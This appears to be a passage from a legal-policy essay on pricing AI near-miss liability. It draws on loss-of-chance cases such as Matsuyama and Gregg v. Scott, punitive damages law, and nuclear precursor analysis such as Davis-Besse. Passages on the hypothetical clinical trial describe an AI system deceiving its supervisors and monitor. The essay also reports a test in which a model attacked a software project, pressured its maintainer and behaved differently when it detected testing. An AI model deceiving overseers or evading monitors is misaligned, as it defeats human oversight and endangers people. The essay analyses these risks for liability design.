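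The Washington Supreme Court allowed such a claim in 1983, in *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative of Puget Sound*. According to Miller (1985), a delay in diagnosing Leslie Herskovits's lung cancer reduced his chance of survival from 39 to 25 percent. The trial judge had dismissed the lawsuit because he would probably have died anyway. A majority of the Supreme Court disagreed, but the court later noted that no single opinion had five votes. The lead opinion relaxed the test for whether the delay had caused his death, while four other justices treated the lost chance as the injury.

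Only the four justices' approach could help the plaintiffs in a near-miss case. A relaxed causation test makes it easier to hold a defendant liable for harm that happened, but in a near miss no catastrophe has happened. Pennsylvania's courts use such a test. In *Smith v. Kannarkatt* (October 29, 2026), an oncologist had treated a woman for breast cancer for about a year when she had a rare lymphoma. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that her family could go to a jury with expert evidence that the mistake had increased the risk of harm, but the test also requires that "such harm did in fact result". *Pennsylvania Supreme Court to Review Issues Regarding Vicarious Liability* (Caffrey, Palumbos and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same court will now decide, with a judgment of more than $207 million at stake, whether a jury may base liability on either increased risk or ordinary causation.

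In *Smith v. Providence Health & Services* (Justia), Oregon's highest court treated a lost chance as a harm in itself. A stroke patient had missed a treatment that gives patients a much better outcome 33 percent of the time, and the court let him sue for losing that chance.

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum*, from 2008, shows how to put a price on one. Kimiyoshi Matsuyama first told his doctor about heartburn in 1995. The doctor knew that he had a high risk of stomach cancer but ordered no test that could have found it until 1999, the year Matsuyama died. The jury valued his death at $875,000 and found that he had a 37.5 percent chance of survival when the negligence began. It awarded

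$875,000 × 0.375 = $328,125.

The court then set out the full method for future cases. A jury finds the patient's chance of survival before and after the negligence, subtracts the second from the first, and multiplies the difference by the damages for the death. If the damages for a death are $600,000 and negligence cuts the chance of survival from 45 to 15 percent, the family receives $600,000 × 0.30, or $180,000. The trial judge in *Matsuyama* had left out the subtraction, so the jury had to assume that the negligence left no chance of survival. Witnesses had put the remaining chance between 0 and 5 percent. Subtracting 5 percent would have made the award $284,375, but the defendants had not objected to the error in time.

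Weil's N has the same form. M replaces the value of one death, and p is how much the deployment reduced everyone's chance of avoiding the catastrophe.

The Massachusetts method also bears on whether a near-miss award should be N or N/q. Of 100 patients like the one in the court's example, 15 survive despite the negligence, 30 die because of it and 55 would have died anyway. The negligence costs 30 × $600,000, or $18 million. If only the 85 bereaved families sue, the doctors pay 85 × $180,000, or $15.3 million. To charge the full cost, the court would have to divide each award by 0.85, the chance of a death that leads to a lawsuit. The court did not do this, but the shortfall in its example is only 15 percent. For a near miss that had a 10 percent chance of happening, the shortfall would be 90 percent.

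### When a small chance is more than speculation

The doctors in *Matsuyama* argued that a statistical chance of survival was too speculative to compensate. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court replied that the size of a probability is separate from how confidently anyone can estimate it. An estimate of 49 percent is no more speculative than one of 51 percent if the evidence is equally good. This reasoning helps Weil, since it implies that a probability of 0.2 percent is not speculative merely because it is small.

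But the court relied on the quality of the evidence. It cited a 1934 case in which it had rejected a claim over undiagnosed scarlet fever because nothing showed that the patient would probably have done better with proper care. By 2008, doctors routinely used survival rates for each stage of many cancers. The jury found that Matsuyama's cancer was at stage 2, for which the plaintiff's expert put survival at 30 to 50 percent and the defence's expert at 25 to 40 percent. Between the lowest and highest of these estimates, the award would have varied by a factor of two, from $218,750 to $437,500.

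The court also limited its decision to medical malpractice. It reasoned that good statistics are more often available in that field, that doctors undertake to give patients the best chance they can, and that patients can do little to protect themselves. The people threatened by an AI catastrophe are at least as helpless as patients, but the developer has made them no such promise, and good statistics on the risk don't exist.

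### Why other courts refuse

In *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected the loss-of-chance doctrine for medical cases by three votes to two. Dr Scott had told Malcolm Gregg that a lump under his arm was harmless. The lump was cancerous, and the nine-month delay in treatment reduced his chance of surviving ten years free of disease from 42 to 25 percent.

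Lord Hoffmann objected that a disease has a definite cause even when nobody can identify it. Courts deal with this by making the claimant prove the cause, and he saw no reason to treat illness as a matter of chance. He also thought the change would affect insurers and the National Health Service so much that Parliament should decide. He accepted that English courts do value some chances that depend on other people's choices, mostly when the loss is financial. Whether an AI system causes a catastrophe would depend partly on how people responded to it, so his argument from natural causes applies less well to a near miss than to a tumour.

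Baroness Hale worried about how compensating lost chances would affect ordinary injury claims. Suppose a leg is worth £100,000 and negligence destroys a 90 percent chance of saving it. The patient currently receives the full £100,000 but would receive £90,000 if courts paid only for lost chances. A patient who lost a 20 percent chance would receive £20,000 instead of nothing. If claimants could choose between the two rules, she wrote, defendants would face "heads you lose everything, tails I win something". This objection has little force against near-miss awards, because nobody could claim full damages for a catastrophe that never happened.

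Gregg's survival also complicated his claim. By the time the Lords gave judgment, his prospects seemed good, and Lord Phillips thought the statistics from the trial no longer described his case. He was more open to awarding damages for a lost chance once the feared outcome had happened. In a near-miss case, everyone has outlived the danger by the time of trial. Weil avoids this difficulty by fixing p at deployment. That makes sense for deterrence, but if the aim is compensation, it is hard to say what people lost from a danger that has passed.

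Even Lord Nicholls, who would have awarded Gregg damages, set limits that a near-miss award would exceed. He called it irrational to compensate the loss of a 55 percent chance but not a 45 percent one. Yet he would have allowed claims only from patients already ill, not from people merely exposed to a dangerous substance. He would also have required a substantial chance, such as 1 in 3 or 1 in 4, and the highest estimate in the test case is 1 in 20.

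American states disagree about the loss-of-chance doctrine. The law firm Troutman (2013) listed 22 jurisdictions that accepted some version of it, added Minnesota that May, and named nine states that had rejected it. Since then, Oregon has accepted it and others have rejected it. Relias Media's *North Carolina Supreme Court Rejects Loss of Chance Doctrine* describes a plaintiff who argued that a 15 or 30 percent chance of a better outcome was measurable and should therefore be compensated. The court left any change in the standard of causation to the legislature. Mississippi's highest court declined to make damages proportional to the lost chance, according to JURIST's *Mississippi Supreme Court declines to overturn loss-of-a-chance framework for medical malpractice cases* (2019). In *Cohan v. Medical Imaging Consultants* (Justia, 2017), Nebraska's highest court refused to adopt the doctrine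 but ordered a new trial because the patient had evidence of harm that met the ordinary standard.

The Texas Supreme Court's reason is the most awkward for Weil. The court said in 1993 that if deterrence were tort law's only purpose, courts could "award damages on the basis of negligence alone", without asking what the negligence had caused (quoted in a dissent in a later Washington case, published by Justia). Weil still requires an injured plaintiff, but nearly all of the award he proposes is for harm that nobody suffered.

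### Risks that an injury leaves behind

Some courts also award damages for harm that may still happen. In *Petriello v. Kalman* (1990), a woman had lost part of her small intestine because of a botched operation, which left her with an 8 to 16 percent chance of a future bowel obstruction. Connecticut's highest court held that a jury could award the full damages for an obstruction multiplied by its probability. If an obstruction would justify $500,000, the jury could award $40,000 to $80,000 for the risk.

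The Illinois Supreme Court adopted the same approach in *Dillon v. Evanston Hospital* (2002), after doctors left a piece of catheter in a woman's heart. Witnesses' estimates of her risk of infection ranged from close to zero to 20 percent. The jury awarded $500,000 for the increased risk of future injuries. The court allowed such awards in principle but ordered a new trial on that part of the damages, because the jury instructions had not explained that the award must reflect the probability of harm and rest on evidence rather than speculation. *Dillon* is probably the most helpful of these cases for Weil, since the court didn't treat wide disagreement about a small risk as a reason to award nothing.

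In *Mauro v. Raymark Industries* (1989), New Jersey's highest court refused to award damages for a repairman's increased risk of cancer because his expert could not say that cancer was probable. Asbestos had already thickened the lining of his lungs, and the court allowed damages for medical checks and his present distress. He could sue again if he developed cancer. Waiting is a sensible way to avoid guessing at p when the plaintiff and the courts will still be there later. It does not work for an uninsurable catastrophe, because nobody would pay after the harm occurred.

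A bigger obstacle for Weil is that the injuries themselves put the women in Connecticut and Illinois in danger. In the clinical trial, the patients' illness and the risk of catastrophe both come from the system's behaviour, but the illness doesn't make a catastrophe any more likely. Lord Hoffmann criticized a similar argument in *Gregg*, in which a claimant would use one injury as a "hook" for a claim about damage that the injury had not caused. He thought such a rule lacked principle and would lead to endless disputes about what counted as an injury. Weil's elasticity term gives a reason for linking the two harms, because it depends on whether the same precaution would have reduced both. But it links them through the developer's choices, whereas the courts in *Petriello* and *Dillon* relied on a physical link between the injury and the plaintiff's future risk.

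### Paying for tests instead of the risk

Courts can respond to a danger without putting a dollar value on it by making the defendant pay for medical monitoring, or regular tests to catch a disease early. In the Fourth Circuit's *Sommerville v. Union Carbide Corporation* (2025), Lee Ann Sommerville said that a chemical plant in West Virginia had exposed her to ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer. Though not ill, she wanted the plant's owners to pay for tests. West Virginia requires such a plaintiff to prove that the defendant's wrongdoing significantly exposed her to a proven hazard and that she has an increased risk of a serious disease. She must also prove that the risk makes extra tests reasonably necessary and that tests can detect the disease early.

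In a medical monitoring case, the award is the cost of the tests, so the probability of harm, p, matters only for deciding whether someone needs them. If tests cost $500 a year for 30 years, the defendant owes $15,000 before discounting, whether the risk of cancer is 1 percent or 5 percent. The closest equivalent in a near-miss case would be to charge the developer for checks that the incident made necessary, such as examining every other copy of the system for the same deception. Experts who disagreed about p by a factor of 2,500 might still agree that those checks were worth doing. The award would not cover the risk the developer had already imposed.

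The trial judge had dismissed Sommerville's case because of *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), in which the U.S. Supreme Court limited who can sue over a risk. As the Fourth Circuit recounts, the credit agency TransUnion had put alerts in more than 8,000 people's files that wrongly marked them as possible terrorists or serious criminals. It sent 1,853 of those people's reports to other businesses. The justices held that those 1,853 could recover damages for the agency's careless procedures, but that the other 6,300 or so could not. A risk of future harm can justify an order to prevent the harm, but in federal court the risk alone isn't enough for damages.

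The decision is striking because the risk could be roughly estimated from observed cases. TransUnion had sent out the reports of nearly a quarter of the group, yet the Court gave the rest nothing for having faced the same danger. People whose only complaint was that an AI system might have killed them would presumably fare no better. The hundred patients could still sue because the drug made them ill, but they would have to rely on punitive damages to recover for the larger risk. State courts can set their own rules about who may sue.

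The appeals court voted two to one to revive Sommerville's lawsuit. The majority reasoned that her injury was the exposure itself and her present need to pay for tests, not a possible cancer. In May 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal. *High Court Refuses To Hear Challenge To Expert Ruling* (Mealey's, 2026) describes that appeal as a dispute about expert evidence, so the refusal reveals little about how the justices view monitoring claims.

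### Potential harm in punitive damages

The law of punitive damages comes closest to Weil's idea, because judges consider harm that could have happened but didn't. In *TXO*, an oil and gas case, the main opinion upheld a $10 million punitive award on $19,000 of actual damages. It used an example from West Virginia's highest court, in which a man fires a gun into a crowd and, by luck, breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. This is a near miss, though on a much smaller scale than an AI catastrophe, and a jury could reasonably award $10 in compensation and thousands of dollars in punitive damages.

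The victim in *TXO* argued that the scheme could have cost it between $5 million and $8.3 million. Only three justices joined the main opinion, which concluded that the award would not be shockingly large even if the potential loss was just $1 million. But in *BMW v. Gore* a majority endorsed the comparison with potential harm. The ratio of punitive damages to potential harm in *TXO* was no more than 10 to 1, compared with 526 to 1 for actual damages.

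None of these opinions multiplied the potential loss by its probability, and in a near miss that step can greatly increase the ratio of punitive damages to harm. Suppose the catastrophe would kill everyone and each life is worth $10 million. The potential harm to the hundred patients is then $1 billion, and a $2 billion award has a ratio of 2 to 1, well within single digits. If the court multiplies the harm by a p of 0.2 percent, it falls to $2 million and the ratio rises to 1,000 to 1. This calculation counts only the patients' own lives, as *Philip Morris* requires.

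A developer's lawyer would have the stronger argument here. In *TXO* and *Gore*, the justices spoke of the harm "likely to result" from the defendant's conduct, and a harm with a 1 in 500 chance isn't likely. TXO had also planned the loss that its victim escaped. If judges compared awards with any conceivable loss, almost every defendant could face an enormous award, including a speeding driver who might have hit a full school bus.

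### How a near miss compares

The cases differ from a near miss in what evidence supported the probability, who bore the risk, how large the loss could be, and how much the experts disagreed.

| Case | Basis for the probability | Who bore the risk | Limit on the loss | Range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Matsuyama* | Survival rates by cancer stage | One patient | One life | 25% to 50% |
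| *Petriello* | Medical experience | One patient | One person's injuries | 8% to 16% |
| *Dillon* | Medical experience | One patient | One person's injuries | Near zero to 20% |
| *TXO* | None, as the court did not estimate one | One intended victim | The royalties at stake | Not applicable |
| Test case | Expert judgment | Everyone | Open to dispute | 0.002% to 5% |

The limit on the loss also limits how much a bad estimate of p can change the award. A jury in *Matsuyama* that wrongly set p at 100 percent would have awarded $875,000. For a $1 trillion loss, an error of a hundredth of a percentage point in p changes the award by $100 million.

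Who was at risk affects who should receive the money. The loss-of-chance doctrine supports paying each patient for the risk to that patient, but it gives a plaintiff no claim to compensation for the risk to the other eight billion people. A legislature could solve this by sending most of the award to a public fund, but the award would then look much more like a fine.

Courts sometimes put a monetary value on a chance without observed frequencies. In 1911, an English court upheld damages for a woman after a beauty contest's organizer wrongly kept her out of the final round. English courts also value the claim a client can no longer pursue because a solicitor missed a deadline. Lord Nicholls explained that judges can do this from the evidence and legal issues in the lost case. The client can't lose more than the claim was worth. Judges also know from experience how lawsuits turn out, but they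 have no comparable experience of AI catastrophes.

Weil can therefore cite good precedents for multiplying a probability by a value, even when the probability is small. Those precedents mostly concern probabilities based on observed frequencies, and a court could follow them for the part of p that tests can measure. If a system deceived its supervisors in 40 of 1,000 realistic trials, an expert could defend a 4 percent rate much as a cancer specialist defends a survival rate. But to arrive at a p of 0.2 percent, the expert would also have to testify that one such deception in 20 would end in catastrophe, with no observed catastrophes from which to estimate that rate.

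## What a near miss reveals about the risk behind it

Nuclear regulators also have to estimate how often a small failure would end in disaster, and they have few disasters to count. They use accident precursor analysis, which takes an incident that did little harm and estimates how likely it was to become a serious accident.

### From an incident to a probability

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run a precursor programme since 1979. A review group had recommended more use of operating records the year before, and the programme began shortly after the Three Mile Island accident (Sattison, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, 2004). American law requires plants to report failures of safety functions, and inspectors based at each plant would readily notice a missing report. Plants file 300 to 400 reports a year, according to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary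 Description* (2020). Reviewers discard about 85 percent of them at the first screening.

For the rest, an analyst uses an event tree, a diagram that starts with something going wrong and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. Each branch has a probability, ideally taken from records of how often that kind of equipment fails. Suppose a plant that loses outside power has two backup generators, each of which fails to start 2 percent of the time. If both fail, operators are too late to restore power in 10 percent of cases. The chance that a loss of outside power damages the core is then

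0.02 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.00004, or 4 in 100,000.

Now suppose that the plant really does lose outside power and the first generator doesn't start, but the second one does and the core is unharmed. The analyst sets the two failures that happened to 1 and leaves the other probabilities alone:

1 × 1 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 2 in 1,000.

The analyst keeps the second generator's failure probability at 2 percent even though it worked, because it could have failed. The result is the conditional core damage probability. If equipment was broken for a while but nothing set off an accident, the analyst instead calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage over that period. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* generally counts an event as a precursor if either figure is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. In one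 ten-year period the NRC recorded 138 precursors, none of them significant.

Calculating an award of N/q requires a very similar number. If every catastrophe had to pass through a particular kind of near miss, the conditional probability of catastrophe after one would be p/q. A court could estimate this probability by looking only at the remaining safeguards, then multiply it by M, without estimating p or q separately.

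### The hole at Davis-Besse

In early 2002 the owner of Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, found cracks in nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. Coolant containing boric acid had leaked out, probably for six to eight years, and eaten a cavity into the steel. According to the NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005), only the stainless steel lining still held back the coolant over about 16.5 square inches. The plant had two other faults. Debris could have clogged the sump that collects leaked water for reuse, and the high-pressure pumps could have failed if debris reached them.

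The analysis covers the year before the discovery. Its likeliest route to core damage had three steps.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The lid fails and causes a large leak | 2.6% |
| Debris clogs the sump | 20% |
| Cooling fails because of the clogged sump | 80% |
| All three | 0.42% |

Other routes brought the total to about 0.6 percent, six times the threshold for a significant precursor.

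The NRC gave no formal range of uncertainty because nobody had established one for the inputs that mattered most. Instead, it varied its assumptions and got results from 0.2 to 4 percent. The highest results assumed that the sump always fails, which the NRC considered unrealistic. Some of the inputs were judgments much like those in the test case. The 20 percent probability of sump failure is the geometric mean of low and high estimates of 10 and 40 percent. Experts also had to judge how large the cavity had been a year earlier, and the NRC acknowledged that different experts or different questions could have changed the result.

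The main dispute was about an estimate made before anyone knew of the cavity. In late 2001 the NRC considered ordering the plant to shut down for inspection by the end of the year, but let it run until mid-February. It estimated that the delay added about 5 in a million to the chance of core damage. The General Accounting Office, which investigates agencies for Congress, concluded that this was too low, mainly because it ignored corrosion. The NRC (2004) replied that regulators have to rely on what plant owners tell them, and that its staff had not anticipated such extensive corrosion. It also said the Office had confused the estimate behind the decision with an intermediate figure of 5 in 100,000 for a full year.

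The later analysis makes it possible to check that annual figure.

| Faults included | Added chance of core damage over a year |
|---|---|
| Cracked nozzles only | 0.005% |
| Cavity in the lid only | 0.06% |
| Cavity, nozzles, sump and pumps | 0.6% |

The first row is the same 5 in 100,000. The NRC had estimated the danger it knew about quite well, but the total danger was about 120 times as large. A sum over tested pathways, which Weil treats as a lower bound on N, could be too low by a similar factor even if every test was accurate. The faults also made each other worse. With a sound lid, the sump and pump faults would each have added only a few in a million to the risk.

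### How well the estimates match experience

The NRC's first study reviewed about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. Sattison reports that these precursors implied 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 years of reactor operation. The precursors from 1980 and 1981 implied only 0.16. Plants became safer after Three Mile Island, but Sattison warns against inferring an overall trend from the programme's reports, because its models and its rules for selecting events kept changing.

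Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, compared such estimates with the accident record. American precursors since 1980 implied about 0.06 cases of core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, or 0.2 over the whole period, and none occurred. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because even if the true rate had been ten times as high as estimated, there would still have been a 13 percent chance of no accident.

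Worldwide, Wheatley and colleagues count five damaged cores in about 15,000 reactor-years, or 0.33 per 1,000. Safety guidelines allow new plants 0.01 per 1,000, which would have meant an expected 0.15 damaged cores over the same period. Most of those reactors, however, were older designs with a looser limit. The count is also debatable because three of the five cores were at Fukushima. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives the total as three to five for a similar reason.

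Fukushima also illustrates dependent failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards at once. In the two-generator example, multiplying 0.02 by 0.02 is right only if the generators fail independently. Suppose a quarter of each generator's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as contaminated fuel. Once the first has failed, the chance that the second also fails is about 27 percent instead of 2 percent. The conditional probability of core damage rises from 0.2 to 2.7 percent.

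Analysts also leave some risks out of their models. Wheatley and colleagues report that the NRC's models missed 30 percent of the non-negligible American precursors between 2000 and 2010. Before Davis-Besse, the standard models put the chance of a failed sump at 1 in 20,000. The later analysis used 1 in 5 for a large leak, 4,000 times as high. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group, objects that analysts assume full compliance with safety requirements in plant risk assessments, although plants report more than a thousand violations a year.

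Luck and improvisation are especially hard to model. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, workers kept the core cool with makeshift repairs. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* cites the NRC's estimate that another fire disabling as much equipment would have a 39 percent chance of damaging the core.

Wheatley and colleagues think risk models are mainly useful for comparing designs, and less so for estimating absolute risk. But a near-miss award depends on the absolute risk. Suppose a model correctly rates one AI system as ten times as dangerous as another, but overstates both risks a hundredfold. An engineer could still use it to choose between the systems, but awards scaled to its estimates would be a hundred times too large.

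### Applying the method to AI

Several groups are adapting these techniques to AI. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, say current assessments often rely on selective testing and undocumented assumptions, and they offer a workbook for combining different kinds of evidence into absolute risk estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes breaking accident scenarios into steps and giving each step a probability. Separating the steps would help a court even if the estimates were poor, because the opposing lawyer could challenge a particular step instead of a single unexplained figure for p.

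For the clinical trial, an analyst would set the deception of the human supervisors and of the monitoring system to 1, because both happened. The remaining steps might look like this, with invented probabilities:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The system has aims that go beyond finishing the trial | 20% |
| It gets an opportunity to do enormous damage | 50% |
| People fail to stop it in time | 20% |
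| All three | 2% |

At $1 trillion per catastrophe, the award is $20 billion. That equals N/q if p is Weil's 0.2 percent and the near miss had a 10 percent chance of happening.

A reactor analyst can look up how often a pump fails, but nobody has comparable records for any row of this table. If each probability is typically wrong by a factor of 3, and the errors are independent, the award is typically wrong by a factor of about 7. The award could easily be $3 billion or $130 billion. Experts may also reject the list of steps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that people dispute the structure of catastrophic AI risk scenarios as well as the values of the parameters.

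Dependent failure is probably a worse problem for AI than for reactors. The clinical-trial system got past both its human supervisors and its monitor by deceiving them, and it could use the same skill on anyone who tried to stop it. If the last probability in the table is 80 percent instead of 20 percent, the award is $80 billion.

Unlike a pump, an AI system may behave differently when it is being tested, which makes incidents during tests hard to interpret. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model attacked a real software project and tried to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute reported that no harm resulted. An analyst could set the probability of the attack to 1, but could not do the same for the failure of safeguards that the institute had switched off for the test. A tree for ordinary use would have to include those safeguards with their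 own failure rates. When the institute replayed the scenario with newer models from the same company, they attacked less often but remarked more often that they were being tested, so their lower attack rate may be a poor guide to how they would behave in ordinary use.

Sattison's requirements for a good precursor programme include complete and honest reporting, consistent rules for selecting events, and risk models mature enough to have identified the possible accident sequences. AI developers could supply the reports fairly soon. Mature risk models will take longer, and until they exist, an event tree for AI is mostly a way of organizing expert judgment.

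### How far one near miss should move the experts

A near miss is also evidence about the system, and experts who disagree about p should all revise their estimates after one. Suppose they agree that systems like the one in the clinical trial are either dangerous or ordinary. A dangerous system has a 1 in 2 chance of a near miss and a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe. An ordinary one has a 1 in 12 chance of a near miss and a 0.002 percent chance of a catastrophe. The experts disagree only about how likely this system is to be dangerous.

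By Bayes' rule, the near miss multiplies the odds that the system is dangerous by the ratio of the two near-miss chances:

(1/2) ÷ (1/12) = 6.

An expert who began at 4 percent (odds of 1 to 24) should move to 20 percent (odds of 6 to 24). Each expert's p is the average of the two catastrophe probabilities, weighted by how likely each kind is.

| Expert | Chance the system is dangerous, before | After | p before | p after |
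|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.007% | 0.032% |
| Middle | 4% | 20% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Worried | 50% | 86% | 2.5% | 4.3% |

The sceptic's estimate rises more than fourfold and the worried expert's less than doubles, so the ratio between the two estimates falls from about 360 to 130. The same system would have to cause four near misses, in separate deployments, before the sceptic thought it more likely than not to be dangerous.

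A near miss is stronger evidence of danger when harmless systems rarely cause one like it. If only 1 in 100 harmless systems deceived their supervisors this way, the near miss would multiply the odds by 50, and the ratio between the two experts' estimates would fall to about 20. But the experts would have to agree on that rate. A sceptic who thinks harmless systems deceive people just as often as dangerous ones would have no reason to change their estimate. A court could ask each expert to state, before seeing the details of the incident, how often each kind of system would cause one like it. That would at least stop the experts from interpreting the incident afterward to suit their side.

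### Which estimate belongs in the award

Weil argues that the information a failure provides gives juries an advantage over regulators, yet he doesn't want evaluators to use that information to update p. Whether they should depends partly on whether the court divides by q. The table uses the middle expert's beliefs, under which the near miss had a 10 percent chance of happening and the expected harm at deployment was $2 billion.

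| Basis of the award | Award after a near miss | Expected payment at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| p as of deployment | $2 billion | $200 million |
| Updated p | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| p as of deployment, divided by q | $20 billion | $2 billion |
| Updated p, divided by q | $100 billion | $10 billion |

Only the third row charges the developer for exactly the risk it created. Suppose 1,000 deployments all look the same to the middle expert beforehand, but 40 of the systems are dangerous and 960 are ordinary. The dangerous ones cause 20 near misses and about two catastrophes, while the ordinary ones cause 80 near misses and almost no catastrophes. Two catastrophes cost $2 trillion, or $20 billion for each of the 100 near misses. A near miss suggests that a system is dangerous, but dividing by q already accounts for this. A court that also updated p would count the same evidence twice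 and charge five times the right amount.

If the court doesn't divide by q, as in Weil's worked example, his ban on updating is harder to defend on deterrence grounds. Updating raises the expected payment from $200 million to $1 billion, which is closer to the right figure. Updating can't make the developer overpay on average, because the developer pays an undivided award only when a near miss occurs. Fairness still counts against updating, since the developer would pay for something it couldn't have known.

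Under either version, a jury may use the accident as Weil suggests, to find out what the developer should have known. At Davis-Besse, nobody had measured the cavity before 2002, so its size was new information. But workers had already cleaned boric acid out of the plant's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, which they had seldom needed to do before. A jury judging the owner could fairly ask what risk a careful engineer would have estimated from those cleanings, even if the jurors learned of them only because of the cavity.

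The same reasoning can raise p in the clinical trial. Suppose a reasonable developer would have run a test before deployment that was as informative as the near miss, and the test would have exposed the deception. Then p at deployment should be 1 percent, because the developer should have known the risk was that high. The court would also have to raise q to about 17 percent, since a system that failed the test was also more likely to injure patients. The award would be $60 billion, compared with $20 billion if no such test existed. Hindsight bias may make it hard for jurors to separate what the developer should have discovered from what only the accident revealed. Evaluators could help by using records from before the deployment and noting which ones support each estimate.

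A court should use the updated figure in the next case, because any developer that deploys the same system unchanged after the near miss becomes public does so knowing about it. On the middle expert's view, p for that deployment is 1 percent from the start, and the expected harm is $10 billion instead of $2 billion.
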